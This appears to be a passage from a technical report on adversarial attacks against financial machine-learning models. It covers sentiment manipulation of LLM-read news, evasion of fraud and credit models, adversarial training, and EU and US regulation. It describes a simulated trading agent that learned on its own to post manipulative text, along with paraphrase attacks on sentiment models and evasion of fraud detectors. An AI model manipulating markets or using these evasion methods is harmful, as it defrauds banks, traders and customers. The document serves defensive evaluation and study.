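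*Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* (Byrd, 2025) simulates an exchange where orders move prices. One program learned to trade by trial and reward and could also choose the tone of posts that a language model wrote for it. Another program labelled posts with a sentiment model, added up the confidence scores for each label, and traded on the label with the highest total. Although nobody told the first program to manipulate anyone, its profit rose by 50% on average across nine securities when it could post, and the sentiment trader's losses grew by 14%.

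The dollar amounts make the result less convincing. Averaged over the nine securities, the first program's daily profit rose by about $270, from $533 to $803, while the sentiment trader's loss grew by about $2.50. Most of the extra profit must have come from the historical orders that the exchange replayed, which could not react to what was happening. The increase could also be due to chance, since it is only about 1.4 standard errors if the 180 trials in each condition were independent.

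Short test periods are another weakness. Zhang and Zhang recommend testing over at least one full market cycle, with both rising and falling prices, and say that the two years of tweets that Xie and colleagues used are too short. They also show that a strategy earning 0.3% a day gains 113% in a year, but that an extra cost of 0.1% a day reduces this to 65%. If a strategy would not have made money after costs, an attack on its backtest removes profit that no trader would have earned.

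The attacker also has to get the text into a source the model uses. A company can word its own press release, and anyone can post on a social network, but a fund that buys its news from a few agencies may never receive the post. Xie and colleagues used only tweets, and the PhraseBank contains only sentences about business and the economy, so results from either don't show how well an attack works against a system that combines many sources. Rizvani and colleagues surveyed data-collection software, trading platforms and practitioners to argue that their attack is feasible. Wang and Saxena had earlier reviewed 15 academic trading designs and found none that both verified where a news item came from and compared it with other outlets' coverage.

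None of these studies attacked a live trading system. The closest real event was in April 2013, when hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and falsely reported explosions at the White House. The S&P 500 lost an estimated $136 billion in value within minutes. The false report came from a trusted account, but its wording wasn't designed to fool a model. The number of possible targets has since grown. In 2026, for example, the broker Robinhood began letting customers connect outside AI agents to their accounts. An attack that succeeded by changing a few words would be much harder to identify than the 2013 hoax, because the fund's records would show an accurate headline and an ordinary losing trade.

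## Training and other defences

Taobao made its fraud detector more robust by retraining it on frauds that an attack had altered. This method, adversarial training, is a loop:

1. Take a batch of ordinary training examples.
2. Attack the model in its current state to produce altered versions of some or all of them.
3. Give each altered example the correct label of its original.
4. Adjust the weights to lower the loss on the whole batch.
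5. Take the next batch and attack the model again with its new weights.

The attack has to run again each time because examples that fooled an earlier version of the model may not fool the current one.

Two toy fraud models illustrate the effect of adversarial training. Each has an input m that the thief controls, such as the amount, and a fixed input f, such as the number of earlier disputes on the card. Model A has the logit 2m + f − 1, and model B has m + 2f − 1. For a fraudulent payment with m = 1 and f = 1, both logits are 2. If the thief can lower m by 1.5, A's logit falls to −1 and the payment passes, while B's falls to 0.5 and the payment stays flagged. The models have the same loss on the original payment, so ordinary training on it favours neither, but adversarial training favours B because B has a lower loss on the altered version.

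### What the loop costs

The most obvious drawback of adversarial training is computing time. FGSM roughly doubles the computation in each training step, and a ten-step PGD attack multiplies it by about eleven. *DeepTrust* (2025), a study of Android malware detection, adapts a faster method in which the perturbation accumulates from step to step. Generating attacks on text takes even longer. Hauser and colleagues trained BERT on news stories for two passes through the data in 19 minutes. Twelve passes with attacks generated during training took 160 hours, about 84 times as long per pass.

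Training on altered examples may also make a model less accurate on unaltered data. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, trained an image classifier on batches in which half the images were altered, and its accuracy on unaltered images fell from 78.4% to 77.6%. They suggest that on small datasets this training can instead improve accuracy, because it discourages a model from memorising its data.

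The most serious limitation is that protection may not extend beyond the attacks used in training. Kurakin and colleagues trained a classifier against a one-step attack. When that attack could change each pixel by up to 16 on a scale of 0 to 255, the classifier got 73.9% of images right, compared with 29.5% for an ordinary classifier. Under an iterated version of the attack with half that limit, it got only 3.0% right. They also found that training with a single limit protected the network only at that limit, so they drew the limit at random for each image.

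### A defence that scores better under attack

Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, tested how well protection carries over from one attack to another on nearly 400,000 Lending Club loans. They trained a logistic regression, a neural network and a transformer (the type of network that BERT uses) adapted to tables. They used four attacks:

- FGSM with ε = 0.1, on inputs scaled from 0 to 1.
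- PGD with the same ε and 40 steps of 0.01.
- DeepFool, which treats the decision boundary as locally straight and repeatedly takes the shortest step across it, with no fixed budget.
- Salt-and-pepper noise, which sets a tenth of the values to their minimum or maximum.

The gradient attacks could change only the applicant's income, debt-to-income ratio, revolving credit balance and credit utilisation. The noise could also change the loan's purpose and the zip code. For each defence, the researchers mixed 80% clean data with 20% attacked data, and also tried a mixture of all the attacks.

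Without a defence, AUC fell from about 0.90 to between 0.86 and 0.87 under FGSM and PGD. The drop was small largely because the attacks could change only mutable features. In tuning runs where they could change every feature, the same ε lowered AUC to 0.78 under FGSM and 0.74 under PGD. At ε = 0.4, PGD lowered it to 0.07, which means the model rated a random default as safer than a random repaid loan 93% of the time.

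The results for the defended models are much stranger:

| Model and training | AUC, clean | AUC, FGSM | Defaults caught, clean | Defaults caught, FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, ordinary | 0.904 | 0.862 | 75.8% | 65.0% |
| Logistic regression, FGSM | 0.898 | 0.947 | 71.0% | 86.8% |
| Neural network, ordinary | 0.901 | 0.873 | 77.3% | 69.8% |
| Neural network, FGSM | 0.897 | 0.952 | 68.4% | 84.7% |
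| Transformer, ordinary | 0.905 | 0.868 | 75.9% | 65.6% |
| Transformer, FGSM | 0.901 | 0.980 | 68.4% | 94.4% |

All three defended models performed better on attacked loans than on clean ones. An applicant facing the defended transformer would have had a better chance with an honest application than with an altered one.

Niewzwaag and colleagues explain that FGSM and PGD shift the mutable features by a fixed amount, and that the model learns to recognise the shift. This is plausible because the shift is large. Incomes in the raw data run from 0 to about 8.7 million dollars, with a median of 64,000, so an ε of a tenth of the range would be about 870,000 dollars. The researchers removed implausible values before scaling but don't give the cut-offs. Even if they removed every income above 250,000 dollars, ε would still be 25,000 dollars.

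Recognising the shift would not help, though, if it appeared equally often in defaults and repaid loans. The printed results indicate that only defaults were attacked. The ordinary logistic regression correctly classified 83.9% of repaid loans both before and after FGSM, and the defended one classified 86.0% both times. If the attack had also pushed repaid loans towards the "repaid" label, these figures should have risen. The defended logistic regression also flagged 1,946 more loans under attack, and the number of defaults it caught rose by the same number. Every shifted record was therefore a default, so a model could learn to treat the shift itself as evidence of default.

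This advantage should disappear if the attacker recomputes the attack against the defended model. For a logistic regression, FGSM moves each default in the direction that lowers its risk score, so it can't increase the share of defaults caught. Yet that share rose from 71.0% to 86.8%, so the test attacks must have been computed against some other model, most likely the ordinary one. This fits the study's description of evaluating every model on the same five kinds of test set.

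The argument is less strict for the neural network and the transformer, because a gradient step can overshoot on a curved model. But an attacker can always leave a record unchanged, so the defended transformer's worst-case AUC can't exceed its clean AUC of 0.901. If PGD came close to the ordinary transformer's worst case of 0.868, the defence raised worst-case AUC by at most 0.033, rather than the 0.112 implied by the table.

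FGSM training also reduced the share of defaults the transformer caught among clean loans by 7.5 percentage points. The model labelled fewer of these loans as defaults, which raised its accuracy from 82.4% to 84.6%, and Niewzwaag and colleagues count this gain in the defence's favour. A lower decision threshold might recover the missed defaults, but AUC also fell slightly, so the defended model did not rank clean loans any better.

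The results on a second set of loans, from the lender Prosper, showed the same pattern and probably have the same fault. The FGSM-trained neural network had an AUC of 0.705 on clean loans and 0.811 on attacked ones.

The noise results are easier to trust because the noise does not depend on a model's gradients and affected both classes. Training on noise modestly raised the transformer's AUC under noise, from 0.864 to 0.879. FGSM training did not help, leaving the AUC under noise at 0.858. These results still support the study's conclusion that protection against gradient attacks does not carry over to noise.

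Kurakin and colleagues had seen a similar effect in 2016 and named it label leaking. Their FGSM-trained classifier was much more accurate on attacked images than on clean ones, because FGSM uses the true label to compute a simple, predictable change. The effect disappeared with iterated attacks. On the Lending Club loans it is just as strong under PGD, probably because the choice of which records to attack reveals the label. Leaving the true label out of the attack formula may not prevent label leaking, since *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports it in networks whose training attacks did not use the true label.

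### What a fair test requires

A fair test of a defence should meet these conditions:

- The researchers recompute the attack against each defended model, including any filter or detector around it.
- The attacker may leave a record unchanged, so a higher score under attack than on clean data signals an error in the test.
- The presence of a change does not reveal the label. Some genuine records should have similar changes, as when an honest applicant rounds up an income.
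- The test includes attacks that the training did not use, and counts a record as lost if any of them succeeds.
- The attack follows the feasibility rules while it searches.

The last condition can greatly change the result. On Lending Club loans, Zeng and colleagues first ran an unconstrained attack and discarded the invalid records, which left an average of 3.7 successes. When they repaired each record during the attack and allowed changes only to the borrower's own fields, the same budget produced an average of 2,832.3. Under the first method, a model would look almost perfectly robust even without defensive training.

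Software now automates parts of such a test. *TabularBench* compares seven ways of making tabular networks more robust, and attacks the networks with CAA, the two-stage attack that reduced several loan models to almost zero accuracy. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (Silva, Maia and colleagues, 2026) presents AURORA, a tool that creates new examples for each model and reports both the worst case and the average over five attack methods. AURORA gives less weight to successes that rely on implausible records. But its rule, as printed, penalises an invalid category only when the altered record is already far from the original, so an impossible record close to the original would keep its full weight.

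### Feedzai's training on card fraud

Melo, Bravo and colleagues (2023) avoided most of these problems in *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation*. They worked at Feedzai, which makes fraud detection software, and used about 34 million online card payments from a payment network, 1.2% of them fraudulent. The model was a set of boosted trees with about 250 derived features.

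Their attack changes only raw fields, and the software then updates the derived features. Some updates are exact. For example, if a card has spent 1,200 in the past hour and the thief cuts the current payment from 100 to 50, the total becomes 1,150. Updates are harder to calculate when the attack changes the time of a payment, because each time window then contains different earlier payments. Recomputing every window would be too slow inside a training loop, so the researchers estimated the changes. For busy groups, such as all the payments at a large shop, they looked up the average value at the new time. For small groups, such as one card's payments, they trained models to predict the new values and dropped the features the models predicted badly.

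They also gave each change a cost, based on interviews with fraud experts:

| Change | Cost to the thief |
|---|---|
| Network details, such as the IP address | 3 |
| Location | 4 |
| Time of payment | up to 18 |
| Amount | up to 26 |
| New card with the same characteristics | 33 |
| Completely different card | 49 |

With a budget of 30, a thief can change the location and the amount but can't switch cards. These costs are illustrative estimates.

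Trees have no useful gradient, so the attack uses a search. At each step, it tries a range of values for every field and makes the single change that lowers the fraud score most. The researchers attacked 5% of the frauds in the training data, added more trees to the model, and repeated this with new attacks on each updated model until performance stopped improving. Like Niewzwaag and colleagues, they altered only one class, but a telltale pattern in the altered examples could not inflate their results for long, because the search would avoid any change that raised the fraud score.

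Melo and colleagues measured performance by the area under the ROC curve up to a false positive rate of 1%, since a bank can't investigate many more false alarms than that. The ROC curve plots the share of frauds caught against the share of genuine payments flagged. On clean test data, the defended models lost 4% to 7% of the ordinary model's performance, but they avoided a drop of about 30% under moderate attacks. Under the most aggressive attacks, the ordinary model did no better than guessing.

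Whether this is worthwhile depends on the share of frauds that thieves alter. If the training prevents the whole 30% loss, and performance falls in proportion to that share, the defence breaks even when thieves alter between 13% and 23% of frauds. The study has no data on the real share. It also used the same search method in training and testing, so it doesn't show how well the defence would work against a new kind of attack. Models trained with a small budget were the most robust to small changes, and those trained with a large budget were the most robust to large ones, so a bank would have to decide what size of change to prepare for.

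Zeng and colleagues tested adversarial training on neural networks, using attacks that respect feasibility rules on all but the European card data. The table gives average precision:

| Dataset | No attack, no defence | Attack, no defence | Attack, adversarial training | Attack, clipping extreme values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club loans | 0.308 | 0.105 | 0.316 | 0.105 |
| Online payments | 0.433 | 0.412 | 0.453 | 0.367 |
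| Simulated card payments | 0.626 | 0.501 | 0.577 | 0.326 |
| European card payments | 0.683 | 0.598 | 0.580 | 0.572 |

Adversarial training helped on every dataset except the European card payments, where the small number of frauds makes all the scores unreliable. The largest gain, on Lending Club loans, needs checking because the defended network scored slightly higher under attack than the undefended network did without an attack. This could happen if training also improved the network's clean score, but Zeng and colleagues don't report clean scores for the defended networks.

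### Building resistance into the model

Choosing splits differently can also make trees harder to attack. Suppose four frauds have amounts of 210, 215, 220 and 400 euros, and every genuine payment is below 190. An ordinary tree would split at 200 euros, which separates the two groups perfectly. But a thief who can cut each amount by 30 euros could move three of the four frauds below the split. A split on earlier disputes catches only three of the frauds, but the thief can't change past disputes. Robust tree training scores each split after the attacker has made the worst allowed changes, so it would choose the split on disputes. Evading examples can also be added to the training data in each round of boosting. Kantchelian and colleagues did this with the boosted trees they had easily fooled with their solver, and report no loss of accuracy.

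Robust trees are trained against an assumed range of changes, so a thief who can change an amount by more than the training allowed may still cross the split. Testing is also difficult, because a tree model can look robust under one attack and fail under another. On the European card payments, Zeng and colleagues' undefended boosted trees had an average precision of 0.774 under Square Attack and 0.002 under HopSkipJump. The gap may partly reflect larger changes, since HopSkipJump has no fixed limit of its own on their size.

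A certified bound guarantees that no attack up to a given size will succeed, which testing cannot do. In the earlier five-input logistic model, no L∞ attack with ε below 0.425 can get the payment through. For neural networks, a common method is interval bound propagation, which passes the range of each input through the layers to compute a range of possible outputs. These ranges are often too wide. If x lies between 0 and 1, then x − x is always zero, but treating the two terms separately gives a range of −1 to 1. Such errors accumulate across layers until the method can no longer certify inputs that are in fact safe. Hauser and colleagues noted in 2021 that these methods did not scale to large language models and datasets. A certificate also covers only changes within its norm bound, and switching to another stolen card may change dozens of derived features by more than any reasonable ε.

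A monotonic constraint lets the score move in only one direction as a given input rises. For example, a lender can require that a higher debt never makes an applicant look safer. At Taobao, a rule that extra interactions never lower the fraud score would have stopped the attack. It would also have discarded a valuable signal, because an empty history was a strong sign of fraud. Even with the constraint, a thief whose score rises with the amount can lower it by spending less. Neither Feedzai's study nor FraudBench tested this defence.

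A bank can also limit how much a model depends on mutable features, as in model B of the toy example. Zeng and colleagues' results show when this would help. On the online payments data, an attack that followed the rules but could change any field had 93.7 valid successes. Restricting it to fields that a fraudster could control reduced this to 4.3, because most of the useful information was in the other fields. On Lending Club loans, the same restriction hardly changed the total number of successes, and the fields that borrowers control were enough to fool the model.

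Removing those fields would make the loan model safer but less accurate, since income and loan size help predict default. Attackers can also get around some "fixed" fields. A thief can't edit a card's history but can use another card, and changing cards was among the most effective attacks in Feedzai's study.

### Checking the input

Input validation rejects or corrects suspicious records before the model scores them. For example, a lender can check that the instalment matches the loan amount, rate and term. On Lending Club loans, such rules would stop almost every success of the unconstrained attack, but none of the 2,832.3 successes of the attack that follows them. Validation is still useful against careless attackers and data errors.

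The clipping in Zeng and colleagues' table is a cruder form that moves any value more than three standard deviations from the average back to that limit. Their attack moved each value by at most 0.1 standard deviations, so it would rarely have triggered the rule. Frauds often have extreme values, so clipping can also erase real evidence, which may be why it made three of the four results worse.

Validation can completely remove some attacks on text. A program can convert homoglyphs (look-alike letters) to ordinary letters before tokenization, and exclude hidden clauses by collecting only the text that a reader would see. Neither step protects against a visible paraphrase.

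Attack detection looks for signs that someone has altered a record. *Explaining to Defend* (Straus, Andreev and colleagues, 2025) identifies suspicious loan applications using SHAP, a method that divides a model's score among its inputs. A switch sends these applications to an adversarially trained model and the rest to an ordinary one. Compared with adversarial training alone, this raised AUC on clean data by 0.054 with no loss of robustness. The design makes sense because most applicants get the more accurate model. But an attacker who knows about the switch can look for an application that fools the ordinary model and also appears normal to the detector.

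### Synonyms and voting

Hauser and colleagues developed an alternative to adversarial training for text that takes less compute. During training, they use gradients to find the 40% of words that matter most and replace each with a random word of similar meaning. The model then learns from both the original and the altered text. At prediction time, the system makes eight copies of the text, replaces a random 40% of the words in each, and adds up the model's logits across the copies.

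Voting can undo an attack that depends on one particular word. In the earlier toy example, replacing "fell" with "eased" changed the margin for the "negative" label to −0.3, while replacing it with "dipped" gave a margin of 0.6. If three of the eight copies replace "eased" with "dipped" and the other five keep "eased", the margins add up to 1.8 − 1.5 = 0.3, and the label returns to negative.

The table gives the success rate of TextFooler against BERT, in percent:

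| Defence | News topics | Yelp reviews |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0 | 90.5 |
| Adversarial training | 34.5 | 59.5 |
| Synonym training | 52.4 | 29.8 |
| Synonym training and voting | 3.9 | 4.4 |

Both steps together lowered clean accuracy by less than one percentage point. Voting alone worked less well and reduced accuracy on news topics from 94.6% to 87.9%, because the model had not learned to handle the replacements. Synonym training took about five and a half hours on the news stories, compared with 160 hours for adversarial training. The comparison on Yelp is less fair, since the researchers stopped adversarial training while the model was still improving.

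The low success rates after voting come from an easier test than the others. Hauser and colleagues ran TextFooler against the model without the voting step, then checked how many of the successful attacks still worked after voting. They acknowledge that an attack on the complete system might do better, although they expect it to be difficult because the random replacements make the search less reliable. Voting also requires eight predictions for every text, and the same headline could get a different label if it is classified again.

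A related defence gives every word in a group of synonyms the same embedding, so swapping one for another has no effect. Hauser and colleagues note that this limits what the model can express. This could matter in finance, since a model that gave "eased" and "plunged" the same embedding could not distinguish a small decline from a collapse.

None of these methods is designed for the paraphrases that fooled FinBERT and FinGPT. When a paraphrase has removed the word "rose", replacing the remaining words with synonyms would not restore it, so the model would have to learn to compare the two figures.

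## What the findings mean for models in use

Most published success rates come from attacks on a model on its own. A bank also uses other controls, and some of them would stop an altered payment that the model lets through. Sony's test is one of the few attempts to measure evasion outside the laboratory, and in it a production system automatically accepted 13.6% of altered frauds.

### The model among other controls

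An attack on the model may also weaken another control, depending on the evidence that control uses. A spending limit caps the loss whatever score the model gives. A code sent to the cardholder's phone doesn't depend on the amount or the shop, so a thief can't defeat it by altering the payment. Investigators add less protection than one might expect, because a successful attack keeps the payment out of their queue.

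Cardholders know which purchases they made, so their complaints are the most independent check, though these may arrive weeks later. A complaint gives the bank a correct label for the next retraining and can lead to a chargeback, which reverses the payment. The same trick may keep working until the bank has received enough complaints and retrained the model.

As a hypothetical example of how much a second check can help, suppose the model misses 10% of ordinary frauds, the second check misses 30% of the frauds that get past the model, and an attack raises the model's miss rate to 40%.

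| Situation | Model misses | Second check misses, of those | Frauds that pass both, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 10% | 30% | 30 |
| Attack, second check uses other data | 40% | 30% | 120 |
| Attack, both checks use the amount | 40% | 75% | 300 |
| Attack, second check has the same blind spots | 40% | 100% | 400 |

If 40% of frauds evade the model alone, adding an independent second check reduces the share that get through to 12%. But if both checks rely on the transaction amount, a thief who spends less to fool the model is also harder for the second check to catch, and 30% of frauds get past both. That is ten times the rate before the attack, although the model's own miss rate only quadrupled.

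A bank can't get the 75% figure from its past records, because ordinary frauds don't all have small amounts. It has to run the second check on altered frauds that have already fooled the model. A second model trained on the same data may add very little, as with Fok and colleagues' random forest, which missed nearly all the frauds that had fooled their logistic regression. The US Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* lists reliance on common data or methods as a source of aggregate risk, because one weakness can affect several models at once.

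A thief usually wants to make more than one purchase with a card. If each payment had an independent 40% chance of passing, five in a row would pass only 1% of the time. But the thief will probably repeat whatever worked, so later payments are more likely to pass than they would be if each were independent.

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) describes a four-layer system at Facebook, although it filters spam rather than payments. Each layer uses both machine learning and other techniques. The first layers block attacks at scale, including those that send many queries, and deep learning is most useful in the last layer, which few events reach. The system's response comes after a delay and combines the results of several layers, so a spammer can't easily tell which change made a difference.

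### Whether real attackers compute gradients

Apruzzese and colleagues, who include researchers at Meta and Norton, argue that real attackers use simple tactics and that security teams have reasonably given adversarial examples a low priority. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm from AI, and found no incident caused by adversarial examples or gradients.

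They then obtained about 9,000 web pages from July 2022 that a security company's phishing detector had classified with low confidence. The vast majority were unlike anything in the detector's training data. A small number of the rest used simple tricks that security specialists had known for decades.

This sample favours the conclusion of Apruzzese and colleagues because it contains pages near the decision boundary. A capable attacker would move a page far past the boundary, where the detector would confidently label it harmless, so successful attacks of that kind would not have been in the sample. They acknowledge the broader problem that it is hard to prove nobody uses gradients, and call for forensic methods that could detect such use.

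The evidence about attackers' effort is more persuasive. In a 2021 contest to evade an anti-phishing detector with as few queries as possible, the winning team needed 320 queries but submitted its solution last, while the third-placed team needed 608 and submitted first. Both relied entirely on their knowledge of phishing. Most research counts only queries, which leaves out the attacker's time. Of 88 papers on adversarial machine learning at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, only three gave any cost in dollars. Seventy-eight considered only deep learning, although many fraud models are tree ensembles.

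The argument has held up in at least one neighbouring field, network intrusion detection. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) still cites the lack of concrete evidence that any real intruder has used gradients. It describes blind changes, which need neither queries nor knowledge of the model, as the most practical attack. The study also proposes a low-cost defence, which creates an incentive to show that expensive ones are unnecessary.

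A white-box test, in which the attacker has full access to the model, can be useful even if no criminal could carry out the attack. If a strong attack of this kind fails within a realistic budget, an attacker with less access will probably fail within that budget too. If it succeeds, the bank knows that a weakness exists but not whether a criminal could find it. Athalye and colleagues argue that a defence has to withstand future attacks as well as existing ones, and records of past incidents can't show whether it will.

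An attacker may also find the same weakness without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) models such an attacker as running much the same search, but with changes chosen at random instead of using the gradient. On this view, the gradient mainly reduces the number of attempts needed, which matters little to an attacker who can make them for free.

Models can also leak. An employee could take a copy, or a criminal could study a product that a vendor sells to many banks. Model stealing, the subject of *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (2025), is another way to get a surrogate, though an expensive one for a card thief.

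Automation lowers the cost of probing a model, but by a smaller share when each attempt uses up something the attacker must buy. Suppose each attempt costs a thief 20 euros for a stolen card and 10 euros' worth of time. The 600 attempts that a ten-step PGD attack needs on a thirty-input model would then cost 18,000 euros. Automating all the work would reduce this to 12,000 euros, but the thief would still need 600 stolen cards. An attacker who tests wording on a downloaded copy of FinBERT has no cards to buy, so automation matters more for attacks on sentiment models than for card fraud.

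The database search and the studies of financial models discussed above document no case of a criminal using gradients against a bank, lender or fund. The search dates from 2022 and did not focus on finance, so it can't rule out later or unreported cases. Evasion would also be hard to recognise afterwards, because a bank that discovers a missed fraud sees the amount and the shop but not how the thief chose them. There is good evidence of simpler manipulation, though, such as the scripts that imitated human shoppers on Taobao.

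For card payments, the evidence favours the view of Apruzzese and colleagues that real attackers don't compute gradients. A thief knows little about the fraud detector, loses something with each mistake and has easier options. There is a stronger case for taking gradient attacks seriously when a fund uses an unmodified public sentiment model, because anyone can compute that model's gradients.

### A test programme

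A useful test starts with a written list of the model's inputs, who controls each, and what changing it would cost. Fraud investigators should help write it, because they know what thieves do. Baviskar gives examples of fields that customers or fraudsters can often change, including transaction frequency, merchant category, device data and self-reported income, and of fields they can't, such as date of birth and account age. For a card payment, part of the list might look like this:

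| Input | Change allowed in the test | Cost to the thief |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | Any reduction, down to 20 euros | The value of the goods given up |
| Time | A delay of up to six hours | The risk that the bank blocks the card first |
| Shop | Any shop with goods that are easy to resell | Some time and effort |
| Average spending this week | Recalculated from the payments | None of its own |
| The card's earlier history | Fixed unless the thief switches cards | The price of another card |

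Stating the perturbation budget in euros and minutes lets investigators judge whether it is realistic. On the European card data, a budget of 0.1 standard deviations means 25 euros for the amount and 79 minutes for the time, and a thief could easily change either by much more.

The attack also has to suit the model:

| Model | Suitable attack |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | FGSM on the mutable features, with linked fields recalculated |
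| Neural network for records | A gradient attack that follows the feasibility rules, then a search without gradients |
| Tree ensemble | An exact solver, or a search over the permitted changes |
| Sentiment model | Paraphrases, with people checking that the meaning is unchanged |
| Vendor's model with hidden code | An attack that uses only scores or labels, or a surrogate |

The situation in the last row is common. In its guidance, the Federal Reserve notes that a vendor may withhold the code, data or method behind a product, but still advises banks to validate the product.

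The test should also include simpler attacks, such as random changes within the same budget. Another option is to give an experienced investigator a day and a fixed number of attempts to get frauds past the model. If the investigator does nearly as well as the optimised attack, fraudsters may be able to evade the model without using gradients, which is a more urgent problem for the bank. Niewzwaag and colleagues likewise recommend testing credit models against several kinds of attack.

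AUC and recall don't show how much money an attack costs. Suppose a model can stop payments before any money moves, and thieves attempt 100 purchases of 500 euros each. The model misses 10, and the bank loses 5,000 euros. The thieves then cut each purchase to 120 euros, and the model misses 60. Recall has fallen from 90% to 40%, but the loss has risen only 44%, to 7,200 euros. If the smaller payments also let thieves use each card several times before anyone notices, the loss could be far larger, so the bank should count losses per card as well as per payment. It should also include the cost of any extra false alarms. Because a test set with few frauds can give a misleading figure by chance, the bank should report a range for each result. Baviskar does this with bootstrap intervals, calculated by repeating the measurement on many random resamples of the test data.

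The bank has to repeat the programme after each retraining and compute the attack afresh against the new weights. Rerunning altered frauds from earlier rounds is a quick way to check for old weaknesses, but it can't reveal new ones. The bank also needs to test again after changing a rule, a derived feature or the decision threshold, because any of these changes can let through an attack that previously failed. It should run the altered payments through the whole system. Otherwise it learns the 40% in the earlier example but not whether the figure for the whole system is 12% or 30%.

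### Is one test date enough?

A model can become easier to evade without any change to its weights. Suppose a bank flags payments above three times a customer's average weekly spending. If that average rises from 100 euros in March to 160 euros in December, the largest payment a thief can make without being flagged rises from 300 euros to 480.

*Conditional Adversarial Fragility in Financial Machine Learning under Macroeconomic Stress* (Baviskar, 2025) examines whether economic stress has a similar effect on credit models. Baviskar divided Lending Club loans from 2014 and 2015 by the VIX, an index of expected volatility in the US stock market. Loans from times when the VIX was below 15 counted as calm (166,027 loans), and those from times when it was above 20 counted as stressed (100,976). Baviskar trained a separate set of boosted trees on each group and attacked 2,000 test loans from each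 with ten steps of PGD at ε = 0.1.

| | Calm | Stress |
|---|---|---|
| AUC, clean | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |
| AUC, attacked | 0.9554 | 0.9123 |
| Fall in AUC | 0.0446 | 0.0877 |
| Fall in accuracy, percentage points | 40.5 | 38.2 |
| Rise in expected loss per loan | $333.91 | $320.05 |

In the paper's main result, AUC fell 1.97 times as far under stress as in the calm group. But accuracy fell slightly further in the calm group, and expected loss rose slightly more there, contradicting the abstract's claim that stress worsens the economic loss.

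The perfect clean AUC is highly suspicious because nobody can predict defaults perfectly from an application form. Niewzwaag and colleagues reached about 0.90 on Lending Club loans. It is more likely that some inputs reveal the outcome than that, as Baviskar suggests, the chosen inputs simply separate the two classes well. Lending Club's public files include fields filled in after the loan began, such as the money recovered following a default. An attack on a model that uses those fields would be weak evidence about a model that scores new applicants.

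The comparison also involves two different models. They were trained on different loans, the calm model had 64% more training data, and their robustness could differ for many other reasons. To find out whether a model already in use becomes more fragile when conditions change, a lender would need to test that same trained model on both groups. The attack may also have worked unevenly, because Baviskar estimated slopes with steps of 0.0001, which rarely change a tree's score.

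The most striking claim is that the attack increased the share of missed defaults nearly three times as much under stress as in the calm group. At what Baviskar calls the balanced threshold, the share rose from 0.9% to 2.3% in the calm group and from 1.6% to 5.8% under stress. That is 5 additional misses among 348 defaults in the calm test set and 15 among 364 in the stress test set. Most of the fall in accuracy came from good loans. The attack made the models flag nearly half of them, a result that applicants would have no reason to seek.

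The thresholds don't match their description. The strictest is described as flagging the riskiest 5% of loans, or 100 out of 2,000. It could then catch at most 100 of the 348 defaults in the calm group, a miss rate of at least 71%, but the printed miss rate is 4.3%. The figures make more sense if the thresholds are fixed scores of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.95. At 0.5, for example, the clean accuracies imply 3 and 6 errors, the same as the numbers of missed defaults.

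Even without these problems, the data would be a weak test of economic stress. The United States had no recession in 2014 or 2015, and stock-market volatility is only loosely related to whether households can repay their loans. Two years contain few volatile periods, so anything else that changed between those periods and the calm ones could explain the difference.

Baviskar also proposes monitoring how much an attack changes the model's explanations, as an early warning. This measure compares the explanation for an altered loan application with the explanation for the original, but in a real attack the lender receives only the altered one. A lender could therefore use the measure in planned tests but not to detect an attack in progress.

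The study doesn't establish that stress makes models easier to fool, but testing on a single date isn't enough, because customers, prices and derived features change over time. A better design would freeze one model, attack it on data from several periods, including a real downturn, and keep the attack budget fixed in euros. If the budget were set in standard deviations recalculated for each period, a wider spread of incomes would allow the attacker larger changes. The bank would also need the model's accuracy on unaltered data from each period to distinguish greater vulnerability from an ordinary loss of accuracy.

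### Binding duties and advice

The European Union's AI Act names adversarial examples. *Article 15*, reproduced on the European Commission's page, requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by outsiders to exploit their weaknesses. Where appropriate, this includes measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". That definition sets no limit on the size of the change, so it covers the large but inexpensive changes a card thief would make.

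Article 15 requires measures that suit the circumstances and risks, but it sets no minimum level of robustness and doesn't specify an attack or perturbation budget for testing. The Commission is to encourage the development of benchmarks. A separate paragraph requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) draws a similar distinction between adversarial causes of failure and natural ones, such as a shift in the data. A lender would need evidence on both, since a model that stays accurate in a recession may still accept a doctored application.

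These duties apply only to high-risk systems. The Act counts systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk but exempts those used to detect financial fraud. According to Recital 58 (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu), credit scores determine people's access to money and to essential services such as housing and electricity. The exemption applies when fraud detection is the system's main purpose, according to Mondaq's *High Risk AI in Financial Services*. A lender therefore can't avoid the rules by adding a fraud check to a credit model. Sentiment models for trading are not on the Act's high-risk list either, so Article 15 covers only credit models among the three main kinds attacked in the studies above.

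The duty does not yet apply, even to credit scoring. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended *Article 113* to postpone the starting date for this category of high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. The previous date for credit assessment was 2 August 2026, as the National Law Review reports.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, payment firms and investment firms since January 2025. It requires them to manage risks to their information systems, report major incidents and, at least once a year, test the systems that support important functions. Larger firms that supervisors select must also undergo simulated attacks based on real threats, normally every three years. DORA has no specific rule on adversarial examples, but it covers the systems that run a fraud model even though the AI Act doesn't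 class that model as high-risk.

Both of Baviskar's studies cite SR 11-7, US guidance that is no longer in force. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced both it and a 2021 statement on models for detecting money laundering. The new guidance advises banks to validate models, usually before first use, and to monitor them afterwards. It mentions testing on data from a later period but not adversarial attacks.

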